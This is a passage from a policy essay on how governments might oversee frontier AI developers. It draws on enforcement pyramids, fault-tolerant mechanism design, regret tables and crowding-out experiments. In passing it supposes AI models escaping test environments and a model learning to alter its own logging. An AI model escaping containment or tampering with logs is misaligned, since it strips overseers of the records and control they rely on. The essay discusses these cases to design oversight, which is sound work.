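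The regulator can find out which layer she needs by trying them in order. If talking doesn't work, she raises the penalties. If raising them repeatedly doesn't work either, the company probably can't comply, which Braithwaite thinks is perhaps the most common reason that persuasion and penalties both fail. A great advantage of this method is that she doesn't have to work out anyone's motives, which may not be possible anyway.

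For frontier AI, however, an overseer who follows this sequence deals with the most worrying company last. A developer that can't control its models would keep operating while the overseer tried persuasion and then increasingly large fines. The overseer should test developers for the most important skills first, as a licensing regime would.

An overseer could also increase its help in steps, alongside the penalties. Braithwaite credits the health researcher Judith Healy with work on such a "pyramid of supports". The overseer might start by giving a struggling developer written guidance and end by lending it security engineers. Lending engineers would make sense for protecting model weights, since RAND doubted that companies could reach the highest security standard on their own.

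### Objections to gradual escalation

Baldwin and Black's summary of the main criticisms of responsive regulation includes the concern that gradual escalation may be too slow for catastrophic risks. Braithwaite replies that starting with dialogue is only a presumption, which a regulator can override for a compelling reason. For example, police may have to shoot a man who has killed one hostage and is threatening to kill another.

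Regulators can also stop something dangerous without punishing anyone. In March 2019, aviation authorities worldwide grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, well before anyone had settled who was to blame. An AI overseer could likewise order a company to halt a model that has escaped its test environment, then talk with the company amicably about how it got out. This works well for dangers that somebody has noticed, but it doesn't help when a company has been skipping its tests for months and the overseer, unaware, remains at the bottom of the pyramid.

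Another objection is that some regulators rarely deal with the same company twice, so neither side can learn from the other's behaviour. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that a calculating company will cheat a trusting regulator if it expects to meet her only once. This shouldn't arise with a few large AI companies that release new models every few months. But cooperation in Scholz's game requires a company to value future rounds as well as expect them. If its leaders come to believe that the next model will put them permanently ahead, they may treat the current round as the last one that counts. Cooperation could then hold for years and collapse just before the most dangerous release.

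Companies that deal with too many regulators may also learn little from how they are treated. Baldwin and Black found that several agencies shared responsibility for some British environmental rules, and warned that a company may not know whose demands to follow. A frontier developer already answers to officials in California and Brussels, among other places. If one regulator forgives it while another sues over the same incident, the company will struggle to tell whether cooperating helps.

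The sanction at the top of the pyramid may be too severe for anyone to believe the regulator would use it. Baldwin and Black give the example of revoking a major utility's licence, which would hurt the utility's customers as much as its owners. Closing a trillion-dollar AI company would hurt the people and businesses that depend on its models, as well as anyone whose pension fund owns its shares.

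The usual reply is to add smaller penalties below the most severe one. In September 2026, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for eleven days without any obvious disaster for the company or its customers. This suggests that an overseer's threat to suspend one training run for a few weeks would be credible.

She would still have to win if the company challenged her in court. Ayres and Braithwaite describe British water-pollution inspectors who could threaten only trivial fines, so they played up the humiliation of a court appearance instead. That bluff works only until a company contests it, and AI companies can afford excellent lawyers. A regulator can also lose authority by admitting weakness, as the head of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal did in 1987 when he publicly called his own agency a toothless tiger.

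The legal scholar Karen Yeung objects in principle that this approach bases punishment on a company's attitude rather than the harm it did. Suppose one developer's agents corrupt a hospital's records, and the company apologises and cooperates fully. Another developer harms nobody but argues for months about a reporting form. The second could receive the heavier penalty. Braithwaite accepts some inconsistency because he thinks consistent punishment can backfire and create more victims. Regulators could instead write guidelines to limit their discretion, though Baldwin and Black warn that these may become expensive bureaucracy.

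A better solution would be to make the first developer always pay for the damage and give up whatever it gained, and to let its cooperation reduce only any further punishment. The US Environmental Protection Agency's discounts for self-reporting already work roughly like this.

For a handful of very large AI companies, slowness and the size of the top sanction seem the most serious problems. Legislators can mostly deal with Yeung's objection when they write the penalties. But to avoid being too slow, an overseer will have to start with stronger powers, which are more disruptive and which companies have more reason to fight.

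### What happened when researchers tested the theory

Responsive regulation has influenced governments around the world, but the evidence for it is limited. In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) observes that academics and practitioners focused mostly on the pyramid even though gradual escalation had proved difficult to carry out.

In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) carried out one of the few direct tests of responsive regulation. They asked Australian businesses how they and the competition regulator had reacted to each other during an investigation. They distinguished a tit-for-tat version of the theory from one based on restorative justice.

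Very few businesses seemed to have experienced tit for tat. Among those that had, there was slight evidence that it improved their behaviour but none that it changed their attitudes. There was clearer evidence that restorative treatment improved attitudes, but none that it improved behaviour. The study relied on what businesses remembered and chose to report, so its findings aren't conclusive, but they cast doubt on the hope that one approach will make companies both behave better and want to. For frontier AI, improving behaviour is more urgent than improving attitudes.

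Some evidence supports parts of the theory. Braithwaite's web page about *Responsive Regulation* lists studies that he thinks show it works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. That review found the most consistent effects when regulators combined several methods. This counts against relying on punishment or persuasion alone, but regulators can combine methods without using them in any particular order.

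Ayres and Braithwaite were also too dismissive of small penalties. They criticised America's workplace-safety agency for constantly imposing tiny fines, which they thought destroyed cooperation without deterring anybody. But if Scholz is right that even small fines draw managers' attention to hazards, an AI overseer might use them early, as long as she made clear she wasn't accusing anyone of bad faith.

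Whether escalation works may also depend on what people in the industry think of the rules. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that escalation succeeds when regulators can bring the law and the industry's sense of right and wrong closer together. On that view, engineers who think a required test is pointless would see each penalty as further proof that the overseer doesn't understand their work.

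The most encouraging result is that punishing one company can also influence others. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that when an American environmental regulator fined one plant, other plants under the same regulator responded nearly as strongly as the fined plant. The fine had shown all of them that the regulator would act on its threats. Frontier developers are few and watch each other closely, so one well-publicised suspension could influence the whole industry. Other developers would also notice if the overseer threatened a suspension and then backed down.

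## Combining safeguards so that motive matters less

An overseer could put help, checks and penalties in place from the start, so that she wouldn't need to know in advance whether a developer was well-meaning, self-interested or careless. No single safeguard would have to work on every developer, as long as each caught what another was likely to miss. If she started with persuasion and learned what a company needed by watching how it responded, a frontier developer could do serious harm in the meantime.

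### Rewarding the altruist and the egoist for the same act

When Le Grand argued for robust policies in 1997, he first considered treating everyone as self-interested, which seems the safest choice for a government that doesn't know what motivates people. He imagined a hospital that pays fixed salaries, where most doctors work as hard as they can but a few consultants spend their time playing golf. If the hospital starts paying for performance, the dedicated doctors carry on as before and the others have a reason to work.

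Le Grand saw two problems with this. The dedicated doctors might start to think more about money, which is a form of crowding out. That wouldn't hurt patients if the pay scheme rewarded exactly the right work, because selfish doctors would then do it too. But doctors can manipulate performance figures, and the hospital may now have more doctors who want to do so.

He preferred schemes in which one act satisfies both motives, like the grants for improving doctors' surgeries. Another scheme gave some family doctors a budget for their patients' care and let them keep any surplus if they spent it on something that benefited patients. A doctor could hire more staff, which might improve the service and shorten their own day.

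An overseer could offer AI developers a quicker review before release if they let outside testers in early. A well-meaning developer would want the testers anyway, a self-interested one would want to launch sooner, and a careless one would gain testers who might notice what its own staff had missed. The offer would backfire if the quicker review were also weaker.

Rewards can also align the motives of an organisation's staff without making the organisation serve the public. Le Grand and Roberts, in *The Public Service Mutual*, argue that employee ownership motivates both selfish and altruistic staff to pursue the social good, but concede that competition or regulation may be needed to keep results in line with it. AI companies already give many employees shares, so those employees have a financial interest in the company's success and therefore in launches that an overseer might want to delay.

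### Trust, mistrust, voice and choice

Le Grand later spent two years advising the British prime minister Tony Blair, and found faults in all four ways of running a public service: trust, mistrust, voice and choice. Under trust, he told Cheney in *Choice & competition*, patients waited two years for simple operations. Mistrust, meaning targets and sanctions, cut the waits but demoralised staff. It also invited gaming, or meeting a target while defeating its purpose. *A better class of choice* (Le Grand, 2006) gives the example of admitting emergency patients to wards unnecessarily to meet a four-hour target. Voice, which means letting users complain, favours confident and well-off people, and providers can ignore complaints from users who have nowhere else to go. He called choice the "least worst" of the four, because a school or hospital that loses users also loses money.

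Choice works only if users have alternatives, know which are good, and choose on that basis. In *Models of governance of public services*, Bevan and Fasolo (2013) object that patients rarely choose this way. When New York State identified hospitals with unusually high death rates after heart surgery, patients kept going to them. The hospitals improved anyway, apparently because the publicity threatened their reputations, although other researchers dispute how much they improved.

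Choice works even less well for AI safety. A patient who picks a bad hospital suffers for it, but a customer who picks a reckless developer may get a more capable product while strangers bear the risk. Those strangers can't easily use voice either, since they may not know about the danger until it reaches them. A large buyer with wider responsibilities, such as a government department, could still refuse to buy from developers that don't let outsiders check their claims. That would restore some of the pressure of choice, but only on developers that want the contract.

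### Rules that work when some players may do anything

Economists and computer scientists have studied a more exact version of the problem. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, considers a planner who sets the rules for *n* players and wants an outcome that fits their preferences. Up to *k* of the players are "faulty", which means that they may do anything at all. They may be confused, or they may want to wreck the scheme, and neither the planner nor the other players know who they are. Eliaz requires two things:

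- Every ordinary player does best by following the plan, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do, as long as the other ordinary players follow it.
- The outcome is still acceptable when up to *k* players depart from the plan.

If *k* is zero, the first condition describes a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The second condition matters more for oversight, and good incentives don't guarantee it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody can do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. But a confused bidder who bids too much can take the item from someone who values it more. Similarly, a fine can make honesty the best policy for every developer and still fail to stop one that has lost track of its own models.

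Eliaz proved that a planner can meet both conditions for a broad class of goals if there are at least three players and *k* is less than *n*/2 − 1. With nine players, up to three may be faulty. Under his rules, any *n* − *k* players who agree can decide the outcome. If the majority is slightly smaller, dissenters can overturn its choice only if there are *k* + 1 of them and they all agree, because a group of that size must include at least one player who isn't faulty. An overseer can use the same reasoning. If at most one of her sources inside a company might be lying or mistaken, any two who agree include at least one she can believe.

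Eliaz's proof assumes that the players know one another's preferences, which rival developers don't, and his rules can leave some unwanted equilibria in place. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) also points out that he doesn't require that the other players be protected from harm by faulty ones.

The computer scientists' version resembles the three kinds of developer more closely. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) wanted people, such as 500 students in a dormitory, to store backup copies of one another's files with nobody in charge. They sorted the machines into three types. Altruistic machines follow the agreed program even when cheating would benefit them, and rational machines cheat whenever they gain by it. Byzantine machines may do anything because they are misconfigured, hacked or malicious, so this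 type covers both carelessness and sabotage.

The system keeps its guarantees if no more than (*n* − 2)/3 of its *n* machines are Byzantine, even if none of them is altruistic. The prototype could back up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes and recover the data even if three of them failed.

Aiyer and colleagues also had to deal with machines that don't respond. If a machine signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data, its own messages prove the fault. If it sends nothing, a third party can't tell whether it is at fault or the accusation is false. Their system imposes extra work, which they call penance, on machines that respond late, whatever the reason. It also balances the effort required to send each of the messages a machine can choose between, so that there is no incentive to send the wrong one.

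An overseer could respond to every late incident report with a month of daily log checks, whatever the excuse. She could also require as much evidence for a weekly statement that there were no incidents as for a report of one. Otherwise a lazy or dishonest company will prefer to say that nothing happened.

These guarantees hold only if the number of faulty participants stays within a limit. For nine developers, a limit of (*n* − 2)/3 would allow only two. In 2026, models from at least three developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) reached real organisations during tests. The comparison is loose because the limit applies to computers keeping a shared record, but it suggests that an overseer shouldn't rely on developers to check one another when many of them make the same mistakes.

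*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) notes that many games have no solution if the designer demands protection from both faulty players and groups that cheat together. That is a good reason to aim only for acceptable results when designing oversight that must work whatever the developer's motives.

### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose a government must choose one regime without knowing which kind of developer it will face. The losses in this example are invented and include both the harm a developer does and the cost of the regime.

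| Regime | Well-meaning | Self-interested | Careless | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Deterrence | 15 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| Assistance | 5 | 80 | 15 | 80 | 60 |
| Combined safeguards | 20 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 20 |

Regret is a regime's extra loss compared with the best regime for a given kind of developer. Trust is best for a well-meaning developer, deterrence for a self-interested one and assistance for a careless one. Deterrence therefore has regrets of 15, 0 and 35 for these three kinds of developer, respectively, while the combination has regrets of 20, 5 and 5. The combination is never the best regime, and it is the worst for a well-meaning developer, but it has the lowest maximum loss and the lowest maximum regret.

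That comparison ignores how common each kind is. Suppose 30 per cent of developers are careless, a share *s* are self-interested, and the rest are well-meaning. The expected losses are:

- Assistance: 5(0.7 − *s*) + 80*s* + 15(0.3) = 8 + 75*s*
- Combined safeguards: 20(0.7 − *s*) + 25*s* + 20(0.3) = 20 + 5*s*

These are equal when *s* = 12/70, or about 17 per cent. If fewer developers than that are self-interested, the government loses less with assistance. The combination limits the damage from developers that would abuse the help, but when no developer is self-interested, the government loses 12 units more with it than with assistance.

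If self-interested developers do ten times as much harm, the loss with each of them is 800 under assistance and 250 under the combination. The threshold then falls to 12/565, or about 2 per cent, because the combination prevents a much larger loss while its added burden stays the same.

Raising the stakes also exposes a weakness in the combination. With a self-interested developer, deterrence now loses 200, so the combination's regret rises from 5 to 50. Deterrence has the lower maximum regret, 35, and also the lower expected loss if more than about 12 per cent of developers are self-interested. In this case, it would be a mistake for a government to soften its penalties to make room for other safeguards.

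The answer changes again if careless developers also do ten times as much harm. The combination's maximum regret is still 50, but deterrence's rises to 350 because it does little to prevent mistakes. The choice of regime therefore depends heavily on whether carelessness can be as catastrophic as cheating. For frontier AI it probably can, since a model that escapes by accident may be as dangerous as one that escapes because executives skipped a test to save money. Other figures could still favour other regimes. In the original table, for example, deterrence would have the lower maximum regret if the combination's figure for a well-meaning developer were above 35.

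### A combination for AI developers

A combination for AI could have four parts, each chosen to cover a particular failure of another:

| Safeguard | What it does | How it can fail | What covers the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected reporting | Lets staff and companies admit honest mistakes without punishment | A company stays silent | Verifiers look for unreported incidents |
| Independent verification | Sends outsiders to check randomly chosen logs and test results | The records are missing | Standards require complete records |
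| Minimum standards | Make every developer keep logs, rehearse halting a model and put someone in charge of reports | A company falsifies its records | Penalties make falsification expensive |
| Penalties for concealment | Take more from companies and executives than they gained by hiding something | Staff stop writing things down | Protection makes early admission the safer choice |

These safeguards would have helped with the report that arrived on day forty, whatever caused the delay. If the safety staff were honestly unsure whether the event was an incident, protected reporting would have let them raise it on the first day. If executives were hiding it until after a launch, they would have had to worry that a verifier might select that week's logs to check. If the report was sitting in a departed employee's inbox, a weekly statement would have failed to arrive long before day forty. In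 each case, the official could start with the same log checks and learn the cause from the results.

Some safeguards also work better together. For example, if companies that report their own incidents get smaller fines, a self-interested company has a reason to search its logs only when the overseer is likely enough to find the incidents herself. Verification makes her more likely to find them.

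The overseer still has to distinguish concealment from error before she imposes a penalty, but she can do that after the event, using evidence about that event alone. She doesn't need to judge the company's character before she writes the rules.

### Where combinations break down

Several safeguards can fail at once, as in the earlier example where one team's mistake disabled three layers. The logs are the weak point in the AI combination because staff read them to find incidents, verifiers sample them, and prosecutors need them as evidence. If an engineer sets up the logging wrongly, or a model learns to alter it, all of these safeguards get weaker. So the overseer needs some evidence that doesn't come from the developer's own systems, such as usage records from a company that rents computers to the developer.

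People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking. Suppose a developer's reviewers and an outside verifier would each catch 80 per cent of dangerous flaws if they worked carefully and independently. Together they would miss only 4 per cent. If both relax and each catches only half, they will miss 25 per cent, which is more than the 20 per cent that one careful check would miss.

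Blockchains, which are shared records that many computers are supposed to verify, have a version of this problem. Checking takes effort, so a computer may skip it and rely on the others. Laraki and co-authors proposed fines for computers that don't check, and forced errors so that there is something to find. An AI overseer could similarly plant harmless fake incidents in a test log and see whether both the developer's staff and the verifiers notice them.

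Legislators may also pass only some of the combined safeguards. Farrant and Paganelli describe Hume's view that vices can keep each other in check, so removing only some of them may make matters worse. Safeguards can depend on each other in a similar way. If a law protects companies that report their mistakes but lawmakers cut funding for verification, a dishonest company gets leniency for whatever it admits and has little reason to fear that anyone will discover the rest.

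A more ordinary objection is cost, which would weigh most on small developers. If the four safeguards cost each developer $20 million a year, that is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Big companies might welcome rules that keep small rivals out. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because a small firm can train or steal a dangerous model. It makes more sense to base the duties on what a model can do, so that a firm with only weak models has few of them.

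The government could also share the cost of safety work. Le Grand proposed matching grants for elderly care, in which the state would add a pound for every pound a family spent above a basic level, up to a limit. He admitted that such grants give more to those who can afford to contribute more. A matching grant for safety work would therefore need a low limit, or most of the money would go to the biggest developers.

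The hardest conflict is between penalties and reporting. Suppose an engineer reports an incident on Tuesday that her manager has known about since Friday. She is safe from punishment, but her report is evidence that her manager hid something. She may hesitate to send it, and the manager may ask her to leave out the dates. The overseer could give companies a few days to come forward before their silence counts as concealment, although a dishonest manager could use those days to prepare a better story. The overseer could also let staff report directly to an outside body, as pilots can report to NASA. How many staff would still stay quiet depends on how people react to the threat of punishment, which can't be determined from a table of safeguards.

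## Does distrust make developers behave worse?

The threat of penalties can do more harm than good if it makes decent people behave worse. In *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* (1997), the Swiss economist Bruno Frey accepted that laws must be strict enough to deter people from exploiting the system. But he warned that laws that express distrust can destroy citizens' and politicians' goodwill towards the state. If he is right, a government that follows Hume's advice and treats every AI developer as a knave may lead more of them to behave like knaves.

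This crowding out could happen in at least three ways:

- People may take control as a sign of distrust, and stop trying to deserve trust.
- A payment or a fine may change what an act means, so that a duty becomes something to buy or sell.
- A harsh regime may change who joins an organisation, who does well in it and who stays.

Control can do some of this damage without backfiring. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, model a person who keeps working harder until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit. Stricter control gives her an extra reason to work, *D*, because slacking now has worse consequences for her. It may also reduce her satisfaction in doing the job well, by *S*. Her effort changes by (*D* − *S*)/*K* for each unit of added control, where *K* is a positive number that depends on how quickly further effort stops being worthwhile. So control backfires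 only if *S* is greater than *D*. If she finds the control supportive, *S* is negative and she works harder for both reasons.

### Control as a sign of distrust

The best-known experiment on distrust is a game between an employer and a worker, from *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). The worker decides how much to produce, which costs him money and earns the employer more. Beforehand, the employer can either leave the choice to him or impose a minimum. Most workers produced less when the employer imposed one, although a minimum would make a selfish worker produce more, since he would otherwise produce nothing.

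Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine “The Moral Sentiments”*, reports that employers who imposed a low minimum earned half as much on average as those who imposed none, and those who imposed a medium one earned a third less. More than half of the workers who were given a minimum did no more than it required. In interviews afterwards, most workers agreed that the minimum was a sign of distrust.

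Later results were less dramatic. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), and rates its outcome as mixed. They ran the game four more times and largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to outweigh its benefits. The costs did outweigh the benefits in an extension in which 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose. Perhaps people overestimate how generous they would be to someone who trusted them when their choices don't affect their pay. A developer who warns an overseer that strict rules will destroy its goodwill may be overstating the harm in the same way.

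The purpose of the control also matters. Bowles describes a game by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach in which an investor gives money to a trustee, asks for some of it back, and may threaten a fine if the trustee returns too little. Investors who could have threatened a fine but chose not to earned 50 per cent more than those who threatened one. The threat reduced what trustees returned by only 8 per cent when the investor had asked for an equal split, but by 38 per cent when the investor had asked for most of the gains. A fine for hiding a dangerous incident enforces a demand that few engineers would consider unfair, so it should provoke less resentment than a fine for a badly formatted report.

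### When a fine becomes a price

In 1998, ten private day-care centres in Haifa had trouble with parents who came after the four o'clock closing time, so that a teacher had to wait with the children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted the late parents for four weeks. They then had six of the centres, chosen at random, charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of more than ten minutes. After twelve weeks they dropped the fine. These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

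| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled where parents had to pay for it and stayed high after the charge ended. One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as generous and didn't want to take advantage of her. Once they had to pay, they treated it as a service they could buy as often as they liked, and they kept treating it that way when it became free again.

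The other explanation relies only on self-interest. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so a selfish parent might have worried that the centre would eventually expel his child. He learned from the fine that the worst that could happen was a charge of 10 shekels, and he still knew this after the centre withdrew the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini couldn't tell which explanation was right.

An AI law could fail in either way. Suppose a developer fears that it could lose the right to train frontier models if it hides an incident. If a new statute sets the penalty at $1 million and includes no other consequence, the developer learns that the penalty for concealment is smaller than it feared. This could happen even if the developer had no moral motive for the penalty to crowd out.

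In 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced late fees at its 32 after-school centres, and lateness fell. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, estimate that the number of late pick-ups dropped from about 159 a month to 96, or by nearly 40 per cent. They credit the design of the scheme:

- A working group that included parents and staff spent a year planning it.
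- The town justified the fee by the trouble that lateness caused for staff, rather than by its cost.
- The fee rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, from €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour.
- The town could exclude the children of parents who kept coming late, and didn't say exactly when it would.

The last feature left selfish parents with something to fear besides the bill. The evidence is weaker than Haifa's, though, because the town had no comparison group and the researchers had to estimate the earlier figure from the records of 11 centres. Nobody can say which feature reduced lateness. In later online surveys, people who imagined a similar day-care fine also expected to come late less often, although their actual behaviour may differ.

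Psychologists have run many more experiments on rewards than on fines. Frey and Jegen describe a dispute about the results. One review concluded that crowding out was "largely a myth", but it included boring tasks that nobody had wanted to do in the first place. Edward Deci and colleagues (1999) then examined 97 experimental effects and found that tangible rewards, especially money, reliably weakened people's interest in tasks they had found interesting. But in a field test by Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce (2022), pay did not undermine performance on enjoyable tasks. The laboratory results may therefore be a poor guide to what happens in a workplace.

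The size of a payment matters even in the laboratory. Gneezy and Rustichini paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test and offered some of them a bonus for each correct answer. Those offered a tiny bonus, 0.10 shekels, did worse than those offered none. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would make parents punctual.

Small fines seem to have worked on Scholz's plant managers because the managers had overlooked the hazards, but the Haifa parents knew they were late. If a developer already knows about a problem, a small fine may only show how little it costs to ignore the problem.

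### Why medium enforcement can be the worst

A fine may change how people think even when it is too small to deter them. Juan Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran an experiment in rural Colombia with people who lived off easily depleted forests. The players decided how much to take from an imaginary shared forest. At first they took considerably less than a selfish person would. Some groups then faced inspections and fines that were too weak to make restraint profitable. Bowles reports that these groups behaved very well for a couple of rounds, but by the last three their choices were almost entirely selfish. Groups whose members could talk to each other, but not make binding promises, did much better.

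Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2000), in *More Order with Less Law*, explain how medium enforcement could favour dishonest people. In their game, a customer decides whether to make a deal with a supplier, who then either keeps the agreement or breaks it. Without a deal, each gets 50 cents. If the supplier keeps the agreement, each gets 150. If he breaks it and a court enforces it, the customer still gets 150 and the supplier gets 120. If the court doesn't, the customer gets 20 and the supplier 250. The average results of a broken agreement are:

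| Chance of enforcement | Supplier who breaks the agreement | Customer who trusted him |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 237 cents | 33 cents |
| 50% | 185 cents | 85 cents |
| 90% | 133 cents | 137 cents |

With a 90 per cent chance of enforcement, even a dishonest supplier keeps his word, because he earns 150 cents by keeping it and 133 by breaking it. With a 10 per cent chance, he would break it, but a customer who recognises him as dishonest refuses the deal, because she gets 50 cents by refusing and 33 by accepting. Honest suppliers therefore get the business and prosper. With a 50 per cent chance, the customer gets 85 cents from dealing with a cheat and 50 from refusing, so she stops caring whom she deals with. The cheat then earns 185 cents and the honest supplier 150. If people gradually adopt the habits of those who do well, honesty dies out.

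Bohnet and colleagues tested this with 154 people. The chance of enforcement differed between sessions for the first three rounds and was 10 per cent for the next six. In the sessions where partners changed every round, suppliers kept 41 per cent of the agreements in the first of those six rounds and 77 per cent in the last. Suppliers were more likely to keep their word the more rounds their group had spent under weak enforcement. However, the game lasted only about 45 minutes, which is a short time for a person's character to change.

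Weak enforcement works in this model because customers can recognise a cheat and refuse to deal with him. However, people harmed by an escaped AI model never agreed to deal with its developer, and outsiders find it hard to tell careful developers from reckless ones. The result therefore doesn't justify weaker laws for AI developers, but the danger of medium enforcement still applies to them. If a law makes AI look supervised without deterring much, big customers and investors may stop asking which developers deserve their trust, and the careful ones will lose their reward.

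### Do politics and competition make knaves anyway?

One reply to Frey is that politics itself makes people into knaves, whatever the constitution assumes about them. A politician who wants to stay in office has a reason to tell voters what they want to hear, even if everybody trusts him. On this view, removing the constraints wouldn't restore his virtue, and keeping them may do more to cultivate it, because he gets used to behaving well.

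Frey and his critics disagree mainly about which constraints to use. Frey also wants to constrain politicians, by letting citizens overturn their decisions in referendums.

Some experiments support the idea that constraints can help virtue. Bowles describes students at Hokkaido University who contributed more to a common fund after hearing that anyone who didn't cooperate would be punished, even though this didn't change their own incentives. They apparently wanted to contribute but didn't want others to exploit them. In a 2012 review of 50 experiments, Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes found that incentives often weakened good motives and less often strengthened them. A tax on plastic bags in Ireland may have strengthened them. Bowles reports that the modest tax was followed by a 94 per cent fall in use of the bags, and thinks it made carrying one look antisocial.

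Circumstances can plausibly make companies behave badly even when no overseer has shown distrust. The chief executive who cut testing did so to stay ahead of a rival, without any inspector having shown distrust. Frey and Jegen themselves say that finding no relevant crowding out among competing firms would not be surprising. The Hokkaido result also has a close parallel in AI, where a developer can wait without falling behind if the law makes its rivals wait too.

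Frey's premise that there is goodwill to destroy applies less well to a company's shareholders. They want a return on their money, and a regulator's distrust won't make them want it more. His theory is more plausible for the company's employees.

### The company's profits and its staff's conscience

An overseer need not worry that distrust will crowd out a company's profit motive. If the company complies only when compliance is profitable, the overseer can make it profitable. But a good deal of safety work is hard to require by law. For example, an engineer might spend her weekend investigating an odd line in a log because it bothers her. She may stop doing this if every safety question has to go through a lawyer and she comes to think of her job as satisfying an inspector.

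Frey and Jegen describe a perfectionist child who was learning the violin. Once she could earn gold stars for time spent practising, she lost interest in difficult new pieces and played easy ones she already knew. A safety team that gets credit for the number of tests it completes might choose the tests it already knows how to run. Frey and colleagues add that the damage can spread to tasks that nobody is controlling. This would weaken AI oversight, because the most useful warnings may concern dangers that no rule covers yet.

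Conscientious staff can also leave. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over its approach to safety, warning that AI could cause human extinction. By early October David Robinson had resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

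Coxon and Robinson left in response to their companies, and neither complained of being insulted by inspectors, so their departures are no evidence for Frey's theory. The departures do suggest that a company can lose conscientious people even without a distrustful government.

An overseer should care who stays at a developer, as a small example shows. Suppose 40 of a developer's 100 safety staff would report a hidden incident even if it damaged their careers. Each year a fifth of this group leaves, compared with a twentieth of the others, and the company replaces nobody. After three years about 20 of the 72 who remain would speak up, or 28 per cent. If five randomly chosen staff know about an incident, the chance that none of them would report it has risen from 8 per cent to 19 per cent. Protected reporting and rewards for whistleblowers would then produce fewer reports, even though the law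 hadn't changed.

Two resignations and an appeal aren't enough to show whether this is happening, let alone how fast. OpenAI's own staff found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month that Coxon left Anthropic, so OpenAI evidently still employs people who look for problems. If many such people follow Bengio's advice, the companies may find it harder to build dangerous models, but overseers will also have fewer allies inside.

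Outside control could help keep such people if they find inspectors as useful as the coal mine safety directors did, but it could also drive them away. If the head of safety risks prison for an honest misjudgement, a careful person may decline the job, and it may go to somebody who worries less.

### Controls that do the least damage

People seem to mind control less when they have had a say in it. Frey and colleagues compared Swiss cantons and found that taxpayers hid less income where citizens could vote directly on more public decisions. In the most democratic cantons, taxpayers hid a share of their income that was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, or about 1,600 francs less per taxpayer. The researchers adjusted for factors such as income and tax rates, but the more democratic cantons may differ in ways they didn't measure. Asnières also consulted parents before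 it charged them.

Overseers of AI developers could ask engineers which tests would be informative and which would waste time. They should be more careful about asking companies how large fines should be, because a developer that helps set its own penalties may support the law only because those penalties are too small to hurt it.

Rules probably do less damage if they aren't aimed at a particular person or company. *Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2007) examines whether control does less hidden harm when people consider it legitimate. In a related version of the employer-and-worker game, the hidden harm disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. An overseer could apply this by accepting deadlines for her own decisions and by inspecting every frontier developer on the same random schedule, so that nobody has to take a visit as an accusation.

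It may also help if the enforcer doesn't profit from the punishment. Bowles notes that people often respond well to punishment from peers who gain nothing by it, perhaps because the punishment makes them feel ashamed rather than exploited. So fines on AI developers should go to victims or the general treasury rather than to the agency that imposes them.

Some controls will cause resentment however politely an overseer introduces them. In these experiments, resentment mostly made people less generous, for example by paying a partner less or leaving a teacher waiting longer. Losing that generosity is justified if the control stops a developer from skipping tests on a model that could do irreversible harm. It is less clearly justified when the overseer wants an engineer to phone her about something odd that might be nothing, because she has no way to punish the engineer for not calling.

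## What happened when hospitals, doctors and chemical firms were trusted

Most laboratory games about trust last less than an hour and don't affect anyone's career. British governments have unintentionally run something like the same experiment on whole public services. In 1999 the United Kingdom gave new governments in Scotland and Wales control of their hospitals. Health policy had been much the same across Britain until then, and hospitals everywhere remained tax-funded and free to patients. But within two years England was threatening hospital managers, while Wales and Scotland mostly trusted them.

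### Threats in England, trust in Wales and Scotland

In the late 1990s, patients in England could wait more than 18 months for a routine operation after a specialist had put them on the list. The government set a maximum wait and lowered it every year, from 18 months by March 2001 to 15 a year later, then 12, then nine, and finally six by the end of 2005.

From 2001 to 2005 it also gave each hospital trust (the body that runs one or more hospitals) a rating of zero to three stars, which newspapers printed. Six of the nine most important targets for hospitals concerned waiting. Trusts with three stars got more freedom from central control. Twelve trusts got no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Critics called the regime "targets and terror".

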